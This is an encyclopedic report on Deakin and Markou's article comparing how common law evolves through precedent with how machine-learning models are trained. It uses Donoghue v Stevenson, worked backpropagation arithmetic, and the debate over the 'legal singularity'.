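# Deakin and Markou's "Evolutionary Interpretation: Law and Machine Learning"

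## The article, its origin and its main claim

In *Evolutionary Interpretation* (2022), Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou compare how courts develop law over generations with how a computer program learns from examples. The article belongs to the field of artificial intelligence and law, which studies how far computers can carry out legal work. It focuses on machine learning, which builds a model by adjusting its numerical settings until its outputs match a set of examples. Deakin and Markou argue that law and machine learning both adapt to their surroundings through repeated correction, and that machine learning may therefore help scholars understand how law changes over long periods. They also argue that machine learning is unlikely to capture what a court does in an individual dispute, when judges have to extend old decisions to facts that no earlier court has considered.

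The likeness between law and machine learning is as much a part of Deakin and Markou's thesis as the doubt. They use the term "direct fitting" for a blind, repeated process through which a system and its environment come to match. Natural selection is their core case, but they also include law, since it adapts to society through a cycle of variation, selection and retention (new forms arise, some survive, and the survivors pass to the next round). They regard machine learning as another version of this process, because a model in training comes to match its data through many small corrections. "Evolutionary interpretation" in the title does not refer to the "living instrument" doctrine, under which the European Court of Human Rights reads its treaty in the light of present conditions.

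Deakin and Markou set aside the use of machine learning to predict who will win a case. They don't rule it out, but they treat it as separate from the study of legal change. The separation matters because a forecast can be right without containing any legal reasoning. If a tribunal dismisses four out of five claims of a certain kind, a program that always predicts dismissal will be right 80% of the time. A good forecasting record would therefore not by itself refute Deakin and Markou, and a bad one would not prove them right, since it might result from too little data rather than from anything special about judging.

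### Precedent and the instant case

The doubt about individual disputes depends on how courts use earlier decisions, especially in the common law, the judge-made tradition that began in England. Under the rule of precedent, courts decide like cases alike, so earlier decisions guide or bind later ones. Lawyers look for the ratio decidendi of an earlier judgment, the ground on which the court based its decision, and later courts treat only that ground as the binding rule of the case.

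Finding the ratio of a case can be hard. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said that she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposed snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the final consumer if the product reaches that person as it left the factory, with no reasonable chance of inspection on the way. Three years later the Privy Council, which heard appeals from Australia, considered the case of a man who had developed a severe skin disease from new woollen underwear that still contained chemicals from the manufacturing process. It had to decide whether a rule from a case about a drink also covered a garment, and held that it did.

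The 1932 facts could not settle that question, because a lawyer could state the ratio narrowly, as a rule about sealed food and drink, or broadly, as a rule about manufactured goods, and both versions fit the ginger beer case equally well. They gave different results only in the later case about underwear. People who train models face the same difficulty when two rules fit all the past data but give different predictions for the next item.

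Deakin and Markou say that interpretation in the instant case, meaning the dispute now before a court, relies on "the generative power of natural language" to extrapolate from precedents to new facts. In the example, the judges restated an old ground in words general enough to cover a new object, and Deakin and Markou presumably have this kind of step in mind. It kept the 1932 rule and widened its scope. In *Law as Evolution, Evolution as Social Order*, Deakin argues that an evolutionary model can explain this mixture of stability and change in the doctrine of precedent.

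### From seminar draft to journal article

Deakin is a professor of law at Cambridge and, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, has directed the university's Centre for Business Research since 2013. Markou wrote a Cambridge doctorate on law and artificial intelligence under Deakin's supervision and now works at Aston University in Birmingham.

Deakin and Markou had already written about the limits of automation in law in *Ex Machina Lex* (Markou and Deakin, 2019). They granted that many aspects of legal reasoning have algorithmic features and could lend themselves to automation, but described other features as inconsistent with machine learning, including the incompleteness of legal rules when applied to unstructured facts. They were arguing against the "legal singularity", an idea from proponents of machine learning in law. On their reading, the idea presupposes a functionally complete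 legal system, which they called a mirage. The later article makes a more cautious claim, since "unlikely to be well captured" is a judgement of probability about a technology that evidence can raise or lower.

*Evolutionary Interpretation* began as a draft for a seminar on 3 and 4 December 2020, hosted by COHUBICOL ("Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law"), a research project on computational law. The seminar brought lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers together to discuss interpretability, or how far people can understand why a model gives the output it gives. The organisers wanted to practise what they called slow science. Everyone read the drafts beforehand, and the group discussed each paper in depth, without presentations. The organisers hoped the authors would then submit their papers to the project's new journal. The draft's abstract already contained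 both the likeness between law and machine learning and the doubt about the instant case, though Deakin and Markou later reworded their reason for the doubt.

The *Journal of Cross-disciplinary Research in Computational Law* published *Evolutionary Interpretation* on 20 July 2022, in the second issue of its first volume. The article is 18 pages long. Cambridge's repository holds the accepted manuscript, dated 14 December 2021. The journal pairs an article with a "replier", a scholar who responds to it. The replier for this article was Masha Medvedeva of the University of Groningen, who specialises in predicting court decisions.

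Deakin and Markou published the article four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they were writing before an ordinary lawyer could get an argument from a chatbot. The field has since moved toward the activity they doubted. Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, describe machine-learning research that concentrates on using language models to generate interpretive suggestions and arguments, and they report that such models are increasingly used in legal practice.

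### The expert systems that stalled

Deakin and Markou open with an earlier attempt to automate legal reasoning. The idea is nearly as old as the term "artificial intelligence". *The Devil in the Detail* (2022) traces it to a 1958 conference paper in which Mehl proposed using logic to retrieve legal information and draw inferences from it. By the end of the century, the leading products of this approach were "legal expert systems". To build one, a lawyer and a programmer write the law as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, this result follows". A rule for a nationality statute might be that a person is a citizen if they were born in the country and one parent was a citizen at the time. The program asks the user for the facts, applies the rules and gives an answer. It can also print the chain of rules behind the answer, so a lawyer can check every step.

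Rules are hard to apply when their wording leaves open whether the facts satisfy their conditions, as it often does. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle, a toy car and a pair of roller skates are in what Hart called the penumbra, where the rule's words do not decide the matter. A programmer can add a line about bicycles, but the same question can then arise about an electric scooter.

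Deakin and Markou blame the stagnation of expert systems on such "penumbras of doubt" and on gaps in what the systems could explain. That seems right for systems meant to reason as a lawyer does, but cost also contributed, because people had to write the rules by hand and revise them whenever the law changed. Rule-based programs do well, however, where the law is mostly arithmetic, as in much of tax.

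Deakin and Markou's more contentious claim is that the newer, learned systems have the same difficulty as the older ones. They argue that today's developers have far more data and computing power than their predecessors, yet leave the same gaps largely unaddressed or dismiss them as irrelevant. Learned models have been applied to law for decades. COHUBICOL, in a later survey of legal technologies, dates the first use of machine learning to predict judgments to work by Mackaay and Robillard in 1974. Researchers tried neural networks on construction disputes in the 1990s, and the company Lex Machina launched a commercial product for predicting litigation in 2010. The sustained rise in research began only in about 2015.

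### How a model learns

A learned model needs no lawyer to write its rules. It starts with arbitrary settings, makes a prediction, compares the prediction with the right answer and changes the settings so as to shrink the difference. The smallest possible model has one setting, called a weight, and computes

prediction = weight × input.

Suppose the weight is 0.5, and the input and the target (the right answer) are both 2. The prediction is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is too low by 1. A common measure of error is the squared difference, here (1 − 2)² = 1.

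To know which way to move the weight, the training program calculates the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. For this model the gradient is

2 × (prediction − target) × input = 2 × (1 − 2) × 2 = −4.

The minus sign means that a larger weight would give a smaller error. The program therefore moves the weight against the gradient by a small fraction of the gradient's size, say 0.1. The new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9. The prediction rises to 1.8 and the error falls to (1.8 − 2)² = 0.04. A second round, with a gradient of −0.8, moves the weight to 0.98 and cuts the error to 0.0016. Without being given the right weight in advance, the program is approaching it: a weight of 1 would make the prediction exactly right.

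A neural network chains many such calculations together in layers, which makes it harder to tell how much each weight contributed to an error. Backpropagation works this out by starting from the output and going backwards. Suppose that the model multiplies the input, 2, by a first weight of 0.5 and multiplies the result by a second weight of 1. The prediction is again 1 and the error again 1. The second weight was applied to the number 1, so its gradient is 2 × (1 − 2) × 1 = −2. For the first weight, the calculation goes back through the second weight to the input, which gives 2 × (1 − 2) × 1 × 2 = −4. The same method works for networks with many layers and billions of weights. Strictly, backpropagation only calculates the gradients, and a separate rule uses them to adjust the weights. Deakin and Markou's phrase "error correction through backpropagation" covers both steps.

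A model of court decisions can learn in the same way. The inputs are numbers that stand for the words of a case file, the target is 1 if the claimant won and 0 if not, and the program repeats the correction over thousands of past cases.

### The black box problem

Training produces a very long list of weights, and in general no single weight corresponds to a legal ground. An engineer can read every number and still be unable to say why the model's output favoured the claimant. This black box problem matters particularly in law, where the losing side expects reasons. Counsel can attack a ratio decidendi on appeal or distinguish it in the next case, but can't do either with a list of weights. Recent language models do give reasons in fluent prose, but those reasons may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

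Developers have responded with "explainable AI", techniques for making a model's behaviour intelligible. Deakin and Markou mention decision trees, which set out a result as a series of branching questions and show how much each factor counted. They also mention tools that examine any model from the outside, looking for simple rules that link a specific input to a specific outcome. They are sceptical of explainable AI, and repeat other critics' description of solving the black box problem as a "seductive diversion". They say that turning non-linear equations and probabilities into clear lines of reasoning is a problem of knowledge as well as engineering. They also see a paradox, because demanding clear reasons limits the power of computers that learn by example.

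The paradox is easiest to see by comparing learned models with expert systems. A learned model is useful because it picks up patterns that nobody managed to write down as rules. If a short list of rules could replace the model without loss, a programmer could have written an expert system instead. If the list does lose something, it doesn't fully explain what the model does. This argument is good for models that take in whole case files, but weaker where a dozen well-chosen variables carry most of the information, because a readable model can then sometimes predict as well as an opaque one.

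Others at the 2020 seminar responded to the same problem differently. Nico Formanek, in the abstracts that COHUBICOL published, proposed judging an opaque method's reliability by expert judgement and its record of past use, much as scientists have done with earlier computational methods. Frank Pasquale suggested that explanation is part of what makes something law, so a process without it would not be law. Unlike most critics, the sociologist Esposito (2021) saw a danger in algorithms having to explain too much and too precisely, which leaves lawyers less room to interpret and contest a decision. Deakin and Markou instead approach interpretability through evolutionary theory, and ask whether the same kind of process shapes both a model's weights and the law.

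## Law and machine learning as processes of fitting

Deakin and Markou define direct fitting as a blind, repeated process in which a system and its environment shape each other. It is blind because nothing in the process foresees the result. Natural selection produced bats that hunt well in the dark, for example, without any plan for a bat. The requirement that influence run both ways is the hardest to meet. A rule about factory accidents responds to factories and also changes how people run them. In an ordinary training run, only the model changes, and the data stay the same however bad the predictions are. People may later act on a model's predictions and so alter the data for the next model, but backpropagation plays no part in that. Machine learning therefore meets the definition only partly, even leaving aside questions about variation and selection.

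Deakin and Markou probably took the term "direct fit" from neuroscience. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) use it for the way brains and artificial neural networks adjust themselves, step by step, to meet an objective. They adapted it from the psychologist James Gibson's term "direct perception". Their article appeared ten months before the seminar draft of *Evolutionary Interpretation*. Both works also describe evolution as blind, mindless fitting and compare it to error correction in neural networks.

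Hasson and colleagues mainly argue that a system can fit its surroundings very well without containing the rule behind them. They trained a small network, with about 180,600 weights, on 10,000 points from a sine wave, a regular up-and-down curve, using only horizontal values between −5 and 5. On new points within that range, the network did as well as the true formula, but it failed on points further out, up to 15 in either direction. It had learned to fill in between known points (interpolation), but not the formula needed to continue the wave (extrapolation). Hasson and colleagues then replaced the outer stretches with an irregular curve that has no simple formula, and retrained the network on 30,000 points from the whole range, after which it predicted well throughout. They think the lack of a simple rule is common in real life, and in such cases training on a wide range of examples works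 better than a formula.

Fitting is useful only if the surroundings have some order. Hasson and colleagues recall a 2016 experiment in which researchers trained a network on images with randomly shuffled labels. The network memorised nearly all of them but was useless on new images. When trained on the same images with the correct labels, it could label new ones. If the same holds for law, the disputes that a society keeps sending to court would explain much of a body of doctrine, and the cleverness of judges would explain less.

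### The snail case as an evolutionary step

Deakin had worked out the legal version of the process in 2015, in *Law as Evolution, Evolution as Social Order*. His main example was *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the case of the snail in the ginger beer. Before it, English and Scottish law had no general rule that made a careless manufacturer liable to the people its products injured. Courts had made a few exceptions for things they thought dangerous in themselves, such as loaded guns. Injured consumers also faced a nineteenth-century doctrine that stopped people outside a contract from suing over a breach of it. The House of Lords assumed for the sake of argument that the manufacturer had been careless, and found for Mrs Donoghue by three votes to two.

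Lord Buckmaster, who dissented, argued from continuity. He said judges could apply old principles to new conditions, but could not change them or add to them because a particular claim seemed deserving. If the supposed duty existed, a great many injured people must have had a claim under it, yet almost none had ever won. He also saw no limit to such a duty, asking "If one step, why not fifty?" If it covered ginger beer, it would have to cover every manufactured article, and he saw no reason why it would not then cover houses.

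The majority handled the precedents in two opposite ways. Lord Atkin narrowed the cases that seemed to deny liability by saying that their facts were different and that anything the judges had said beyond those facts carried little authority. He read other cases broadly to find a general principle that supported the claim, though none of them concerned a consumer and a product. They included cases about workmen's injuries and one about a railway passenger hurt when a bridge collapsed. Two years earlier, the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn had called these two approaches the "strict" and "loose" views of precedent, and had pointed out that one judge may use both in the same opinion. Lord Macmillan, also in the majority, was open about the purpose, saying that legal principle had to adapt to "the changing circumstances of life".

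In Deakin's scheme the judgment was a variation, one new version of the law among many. Selection came later, when other courts decided which parts of it to keep. They kept the manufacturer's duty to the consumer but narrowed Lord Atkin's "neighbour principle", the much wider proposition that people must take reasonable care not to injure anyone whom their acts will closely and foreseeably affect. In particular, they came to require more than foreseeability in claims for purely financial loss. In 1970, in a case about young offenders who had escaped and damaged a yacht, the House of Lords held that a public authority could owe a duty of care. Later courts accepted that rule, but not the one in a case reported in 1983, which let a factory owner recover the cost of a defective floor from a subcontractor with whom it had no contract.

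In this account, retention applies less to rules than to the concepts beneath them. The rule about manufacturers was new in 1932, but the judges built it from the duty of care, a concept they found in earlier judgments. Later judges have used the same concept both to build other rules and to reject them. Deakin (2002), in *Evolution for Our Time*, compares legal concepts to genes. Genes carry instructions for building organisms, and the stock of genes changes only because some organisms leave more offspring than others. Similarly, litigants attack rules, and a concept changes slowly as some of the rules built from it survive and others don't. Judges also hold on to concepts because a new rule that they could not state in existing legal terms would look like mere policy, which was Lord Buckmaster's complaint.

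Selection works only after the event, since a court can choose only among the versions of the law that earlier cases have produced. Nobody in 1932 could tell which parts of the judgment would last. Deakin suggests that the manufacturer's duty survived because large industrial firms could control the risks of production and insure against them. That may explain why the rule lasted, but not why it arrived in 1932 rather than 1912 or 1952. To explain the timing, he points to the persistence of a Glasgow law firm that had already lost a case over a mouse in a ginger beer bottle.

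### Why a fit need not be efficient

In 1977 the American legal scholar George Priest proposed a stronger evolutionary theory of law. He argued that litigation pushes the common law towards economically efficient rules, even if judges decide at random. Inefficient rules cost people more, which gives them more reason to sue, so courts reconsider those rules more often. Suppose that in each period litigants challenge 40% of the inefficient rules and 10% of the efficient ones, and that judges decide by coin toss, so half of the challenged rules change into the opposite kind. If half of all rules are inefficient at the start, the inefficient share falls to 42.5% after one period and eventually settles at 20%, when equal numbers of rules change in each direction.

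Deakin accepts that litigation selects among rules, and he treats the assumption that judges decide at random as a harmless simplification. He objects that people sue over what a rule costs them, regardless of what it costs society, so selection tends to favour insurers, business firms and others who go to court often and can afford it.

His larger objection is that Priest left out inheritance. Priest's judges can produce any rule, whereas real judges have to build each new rule from existing concepts. If precedent lets only one challenge in twenty succeed in the example, the share of inefficient rules still approaches 20%, but it takes about 27 periods to get halfway there instead of two or three, and by then the economy may have changed. If the existing concepts can't express the better rule, litigation can't select it.

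The 2002 paper uses vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, as a real example of this. The rule's modern function is to put the cost of accidents on the enterprise, but judges adapted it from an ancient maxim about acting through another person. Deakin considers it far from ideal for its modern purpose, but English law has no concept of enterprise liability to replace it. Deakin compares such survivals to the QWERTY keyboard, which persists largely because everyone has already learned it. He expects much of the correction to come from legislation.

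### The cycle in a training run

In their abstract, Deakin and Markou call machine learning "a version of the same process" insofar as it relies on error correction through backpropagation. The steps in law and machine learning correspond roughly as follows.

| Step | Natural selection | Common law | Training a neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variation | Copying errors and recombination change genes | Courts reach different results under open-ended rules | Weights start at random, and each batch of examples changes them |
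| Selection | Some organisms leave more offspring | Litigants challenge rules, and later courts follow or narrow them | A measure of error determines which way each weight moves |
| Retention | Offspring inherit genes | Judges reuse concepts such as duty of care | The next round starts from the corrected weights |

Law and machine learning are most alike in retention. Each correction changes the weights slightly and leaves most of what the model has learned in place, much as a court alters one rule and leaves the rest of the doctrine alone. Deakin's point about concepts also has a counterpart in machine learning, since the error measure applies directly to the model's predictions and affects the weights only through the backward calculation.

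Variation in the evolutionary sense has no close match in machine learning. Hasson and colleagues, in their comparison of evolution with learning, pair variation among organisms with dense sampling of the environment, but sampling varies the examples rather than the learner. A species contains many rival organisms at once, and a common law system contains many rival rulings, while an ordinary training run has one model.

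That one model doesn't vary blindly either. In the earlier example with a single weight, the gradient showed that the weight should rise from 0.5, so the program raised it. A blind method would try, say, 0.4 and 0.6, find errors of 1.44 and 0.64, and keep 0.6. Programmers sometimes train models this way, with "evolutionary algorithms", but it is usually much slower than backpropagation for networks with millions of weights. By the distinction Deakin drew in 2002, gradient training looks more like Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which organisms respond to their surroundings and pass on what they have acquired, than Darwin's, in which variation arises before the environment selects among the variants.

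Deakin's 2015 paper contains the reply that an evolutionary theory doesn't strictly need random mutations, and that directed variation works just as well if there is enough of it. A theory of legal evolution needs this claim, since barristers do not propose new rules at random. The reply preserves the likeness between law and training, but it makes both less like natural selection, which Deakin and Markou call the core case.

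The proviso about having enough variation also remains, and backpropagation alone may not meet it. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) reports experiments on networks that had to keep learning instead of training once and stopping. Under standard methods, the networks gradually lost the ability to learn, until they did no better than a shallow network, one with very few layers. They kept the ability when the program continually reset a small fraction of their less-used units to random values. Courts also have to keep learning, because new kinds of dispute reach them. The experiments suggest that a learner in a changing world needs something like mutation, which the part of machine learning that Deakin and Markou chose for their comparison doesn't supply.

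The other difficulty, which seems more serious, is deciding what counts as an error. Before training starts, an engineer chooses a measure of error, such as the squared difference, and supplies the right answers. The judges in *Donoghue* disagreed about what counted as an error. Lord Buckmaster thought it a mistake to depart from the settled cases. Lord Atkin thought the law would have a "grave defect" if it left so obvious a wrong without a remedy. There was no measure both would have accepted. The decision then became a precedent, and so changed the standard that later courts applied.

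A defender of the analogy could answer that natural selection has no agreed measure either, since organisms survive or don't in surroundings that keep changing. That is a fair answer for a historian looking back at the law, who can count which rulings later courts followed and treat survival as the measure, without deciding whether Lord Buckmaster was right. But it poorly describes what the judges were doing in 1932, because they were arguing about the measure. Engineers also argue about measures and change them between runs, but they don't do this through backpropagation.

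Deakin and Markou's earlier wording avoids most of this. In the draft abstract in COHUBICOL's *Philosophers' Seminar 2020* (2020), they write that machine learning "can be used to model the same process". This is a weaker claim, because a model of legal change need not itself evolve. Their practical proposal requires only this weaker claim.

### Measuring how law changes

*Evolutionary law and economics* (2022), a companion article in the *Northern Ireland Legal Quarterly*, repeats the complaint that the standard economic model lacks a good account of inheritance, and urges scholars to drop the idea that judge-made law evolves towards efficiency. Evolutionary theory could then guide empirical research, for which the article names three methods. Leximetrics codes legal rules as numbers, so that a country's protection against unfair dismissal might score 0.3 in one year and 0.6 after a reform.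 Time-series econometrics can test whether such scores change with the economy, and which changes first. Machine learning can help extract patterns from legal texts that nobody has time to code by hand.

In the "legal origins" debate, some economists claimed that countries with English-style common law have more market-friendly rules and therefore grow faster. Deakin's 2015 paper reports that later research found no systematic link between legal origin and growth. The debate did not resolve how law and the economy change each other over time. *Evolutionary law and economics* takes up that question, and the methods are meant for studying it.

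In *Exploring Computational Approaches to Law*, first published in 2025, Deakin and Shuku (2026) tried this on the old poor law of England and Wales. Each parish paid relief to its own poor out of a local tax. An unmarried servant who completed a year's hiring in a parish gained a "settlement" there, and with it a right to relief. Legislation first recognised this route to relief in 1691, and Parliament abolished it in 1834. Parishes fought each other in court over who had to pay, so the Court of King's Bench repeatedly had to decide what counted as a year's hiring. Deakin and Shuku asked whether the judges had narrowed this concept when times were hard.

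They read 243 reported cases and labelled each decision "liberal" if it widened the right to relief or "restrictive" if it narrowed it. They also scored the language, counting words such as "continue" and "consent" as +1 and words such as "absent" and "misconduct" as −1. A program then found other words with similar patterns of use, which counted as +0.75 or −0.75, and adjusted the scores when words such as "not" appeared nearby. On this measure, the language was most liberal in the 1740s and around 1780. It grew more restrictive from the 1780s, and restrictive cases increased markedly in the 1820s.

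The link with the economy is inconsistent. Restrictive decisions were more likely to predominate in years when the cost of living or grain prices rose. They were less likely to predominate when output per person or real wages were higher, as Deakin and Shuku expected, but neither result was statistically significant. When they used the language score instead of the labels, higher grain prices were associated with more liberal language, contrary to their hypothesis. Recessions were weakly associated with restrictive language, and the association was stronger when they compared each year's language with the previous year's economy. Deakin and Shuku answer their question with a qualified yes.

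Even that may overstate the evidence, because the language score is not independent of the outcomes. Deakin and Shuku chose the liberal words partly for their frequency in liberal decisions. The evidence that litigation was the selecting force is weaker still. If Priest was right about litigation, parishes should have brought more settlement cases when relief was costing them more. Other historians have found that poor law litigation did grow in the last quarter of the eighteenth century, but in Deakin and Shuku's data the number of cases per year did not follow economic conditions. Their data cover only reported cases, so they could miss a rise in unreported ones. The pattern would also appear if judges simply became stricter in bad years, with no selection among rules.

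The study draws little on backpropagation, and its regressions would work the same way if training had nothing in common with evolution. It also required a good deal of ordinary legal reading, because Deakin and Shuku had to understand each case before they could label it. They describe computational and interpretive methods as complementary, and warn that turning judgments into data can lose the specific and variable meanings that legal concepts depend on.

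## Why a new case is said to be different

Deakin and Shuku could score old poor law judgments because judges had already decided the cases. A court with a new dispute has no decision to score, and Deakin and Markou's doubt about machine learning concerns courts in that position. Written out in full, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To decide an instant case, a court has to extend precedents to facts they did not cover.
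2. Natural language makes this extension possible.
3. Machine learning fits a model to patterns in past data.
4. Machine learning is therefore unlikely to capture this forward-looking reasoning.

The premise about language rests on how lawyers write, as when the Privy Council applied a rule from a case about ginger beer to a case about underwear. In an abstract that COHUBICOL published for the 2020 seminar, Frank Pasquale quotes the legal scholar James Boyd White's description of law as a set of texts for circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

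Deakin and Markou's abstract does not state its premise about past data, but Markou (2026) does in *Engineered Autopoiesis*. He compares backpropagation to appeals and repeated litigation, which correct the law's past errors. He says that machine learning can model this correction but not the step from precedents to new facts, which he calls "forward-propagation".

The argument applies less to disputes about facts. In a claim for unpaid wages, for example, the two sides may agree about the law and disagree only about how many hours somebody worked, so the court has little law to extend. The conclusion is also only that success is "unlikely", so one good opinion from a program would not refute it, but a long run of them would. Markou is less cautious in a 2026 paper, where he writes that machine learning "cannot capture" forward-propagation and that the gap is "not a technical lag but a difference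 of operation". At the end of that paper, however, he grants that people who call such limits temporary are "probably right in some form". This concession does not undermine his main argument there, which is that a legal system run by continuous prediction would no longer be law, even if it worked.

### From evolved minds to language

In the 2020 draft, Deakin and Markou gave a different reason for the limit. They wrote that interpretation in the instant case requires "higher-order cognitive capacities", which humans evolved to understand their world and represent it in natural language. They also said this reasoning was "by its nature" unlikely to be captured well by machine learning. By the accepted manuscript of December 2021, they had dropped the claim about evolved capacities and the words "by its nature", and attributed the limit to the generative power of language. They had also removed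 the term "forward propagation" from the abstract. That was sensible, because engineers already use the term for the calculation every neural network performs to turn an input into an output.

The draft attributed the limit to the kind of mind the reasoner has. This claim is hard to refute, because a program could write a flawless judgment and still lack the kind of mind the draft required. It also fits badly with the rest of the theory. Deakin and Markou describe natural selection, which produced the human mind, as blind fitting. If machine learning is a version of the same process, they need to explain why it could not produce similar capacities. They might point to the much longer time evolution had, or to human bodies and social lives, but the argument would then depend on those differences, which the draft abstract does not mention.

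The published version avoids this difficulty and is easier to test, since anyone can read what a program writes. It is also easier to criticize, because if the power to reach new facts belongs to language, a machine that learns language may acquire some of that power. OpenAI had released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, so this objection could already be made when Deakin and Markou revised the abstract.

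### Employee or contractor?

*Ex Machina Lex* gives two more specific reasons for doubt, which Markou and Deakin call the incompleteness of legal rules and the reflexivity of legal knowledge. They illustrate them with the line between employees and independent contractors. Employees have rights, such as protection against unfair dismissal, that people running their own businesses mostly lack. Deakin and Markou (2020) write in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* that supporters of computational law give this question high priority. It attracts them because courts have decided many such cases and tend to discuss the same few factors.

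Rules are incomplete because legislators can't specify in advance how they will apply to new business practices and technologies. A British statute of 1996, passed long before ride-hailing apps existed, gives some rights to an intermediate group called "workers". Roughly, these are people who agree to do work personally for someone who is not a customer of their own business. Uber's drivers chose their own hours, which suggested they were in business for themselves, but Uber set the fares and penalised drivers who turned down too many trips. The statute doesn't specify how much weight each fact should have. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the drivers were workers, with a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday.

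Reflexivity means that courts help to make the categories they apply. Markou explains this using "ground truth", engineers' term for the correct answers against which they test a model. A photograph of a cat shows a cat whatever its label, but in law the correct answer comes from the legal system itself, and each ruling can change what "worker" means in the next case. In *Mapping Precarity*, Mbioh similarly criticises commentators who treat the gig-economy cases as sorting people into the right categories of work, and emphasises the law's power to construct those categories.

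Businesses also respond to the categories. Deliveroo gave its riders a new contract, with a broad right to send a substitute, shortly before a tribunal heard a union's claim to represent them. That right was central to the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against the union.

The Uber litigation also shows that a program can correctly predict who will win a case without predicting the court's reasons. Uber had lost at all three lower levels, so a program could easily have predicted that it would lose again. The Supreme Court's reasons were harder to predict. The Court of Appeal had looked beyond Uber's written contracts because it thought that they did not reflect what really happened. The Supreme Court instead started from the statute and its purpose of protecting vulnerable workers, rather than the contract. The drivers won in both courts, but later tribunals had to follow the Supreme Court's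 approach.

Neither reason separates machines from people as clearly as Markou and Deakin need. Judges work with the same incomplete rules, and human forecasters also have to keep up with categories that change. *The use of AI in legal systems* (2023) reports a study that applied AI to the question of employee status in the United States and Canada. The researchers first collected, annotated and structured their data, and the difficulty probably reappears there, because somebody has to decide which facts about a job to record. A dataset designed before app-based work might have no entry for customer ratings.

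Deakin and Markou also object that automatic classification would hide political choices about who deserves protection. The present system hides some of them too. Davidov (2024), in *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem*, argues that employers in practice set a worker's default status, because the legal tests are unclear, workers have less bargaining power, and a worker who disagrees has to start a lawsuit. He proposes using new AI capabilities to reduce misclassification. Few workers will ever get a judgment from a court, so for most of them the alternative to a program's classification is their employer's.

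### A model trained on the law before 1932

The following example was invented for this report. Suppose an engineer trains a modern model on every English and Scottish case reported before 1932, then asks it whether the House of Lords will find for Mrs Donoghue in *Donoghue v Stevenson*.

It would very probably predict that she would lose. The consumers had lost the closest precedent, the Glasgow case about a mouse in a ginger beer bottle, and most other claimants without a contract had also lost. The prediction would be wrong, but a majority of the Scottish judges who heard her case on appeal had ruled against her, and so did two of the five Law Lords. A good barrister might well have made the same forecast, so we would learn little from the mistake about machines in particular.

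Writing the judgment is a better test. Much of the material for Lord Atkin's opinion already existed. He drew on an English judge's 1883 proposal for a general duty of care and a 1916 decision in which New York's highest court held a car manufacturer liable to an injured driver. A language model trained on these texts could perhaps assemble a similar argument for Mrs Donoghue. It could also write something like Lord Buckmaster's dissent for the manufacturer, and would have rather more precedents to cite. The premise about past data is strongest here, because both opinions were serious readings of the earlier cases and a good fit with those cases would not determine which one the model should adopt.

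A statistical model would also predict poorly after *Donoghue* was decided. Suppose its data contain 100 comparable claims, of which five succeeded, so it gives the next claimant a 5% chance. Adding *Donoghue* raises the estimate to six in 101, or about 5.9%. A lawyer who had read the judgment would advise the next injured consumer quite differently, because one decision of the House of Lords had changed the rule for all such consumers. Reuben Binns described this contrast in 2020, writing in a passage that Markou quotes that fresh data "adds to, but does not overrule the model globally".

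Engineers can give decisions of higher courts more weight, which helps somewhat. With a language model, they can do better by supplying the new judgment along with the question, so that the model can apply the new rule without retraining. Binns's point is therefore much stronger against a program that counts past outcomes than against one that can take the text of a precedent as input.

The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon reached a conclusion close to Deakin and Markou's without using evolutionary theory. He argued that machine learning is retrospective, whereas a judge makes a rule for the present case that will also constrain later ones. The new rule should be consistent with the old decisions, but it may widen or narrow a feature that mattered in them, or introduce one that nobody had considered. The rule that best summarises past cases may not be the one the court applies next.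 A fair summary of the cases before 1932 would have made liability depend on whether a product was dangerous in itself, while Lord Atkin's rule made it depend on the chance of inspection.

Bench-Capon defends an older kind of program for legal argument, for which legal experts write down the factors that matter and the arguments for and against each side. One such program used fewer than 30 cases, and researchers have built reasonable theories of who owns a hunted wild animal from only half a dozen. He objects to inducing rules from large numbers of ordinary decisions, because a few hard cases largely define a legal concept. His objection supports Deakin and Markou's doubt about machine learning, but not a wider doubt about using computers for legal argument.

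### More data and better opinions

Benjamin Alarie, a law professor and legal technology entrepreneur, says the sceptics are right for now but expects experience to prove them wrong. In a 2016 article that Deakin and Markou quote, he predicts that this century will bring "more data" about the world and "better inference" from it. He calls the end point the "legal singularity", at which the law would be "functionally complete" and people who agreed on the facts would rarely disagree about their legal consequences.

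Alarie's prediction is more plausible than it sounds, because whether a case is new depends partly on how we describe the old ones. A case about underwear is far from one about ginger beer in a dataset that records only the type of product, but close to it in one that also records who controlled production and whether anyone could inspect the goods. Hasson and colleagues' network could handle distant points once its training examples covered the whole range, and Alarie can hope that richer data will cover the range of legal cases in the same way, so that most apparently new cases fall between old ones.

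He and Abdi Aidid developed the argument in their 2023 book, *The Legal Singularity*. As Markou reports, they reply to critics that computational law uses the same building blocks as ordinary legal reasoning, namely established rules and facts. They also object to Deakin and Markou's description of legal reasoning as experimentation, because the experiments are on people whose "life, liberty or property" is at stake. Their complaint is fair, because uncertainty about the law is expensive, and theorists who value it for letting the law adapt don't usually bear the expense. Markou accepts that the existing system is slow, costly and unequal, but answers that having the same building blocks proves little, since what matters is how a legal system connects and revises them.

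Even with more data, someone has to choose the richer description, and the dispute in 1932 was about that choice. Everyone knew that manufacturers controlled their own production, but the judges disagreed about whether this control should matter when there was no contract. More records of earlier decisions would have shown that courts had seldom treated it as decisive, as Lord Buckmaster argued.

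Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, instead judges a system only by the opinions it writes. In a 2019 article that Deakin and Markou also quote, he compares judging to medical diagnosis. He argues that patients should use a computer that diagnoses reliably, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. If a system reliably writes opinions that people regard as sound, he would accept it however it produced them. This avoids the question of whether the program extrapolates from precedent. Lawyers follow judgments without inspecting the judge's brain, so it is hard to see why they should make a program pass a stricter test.

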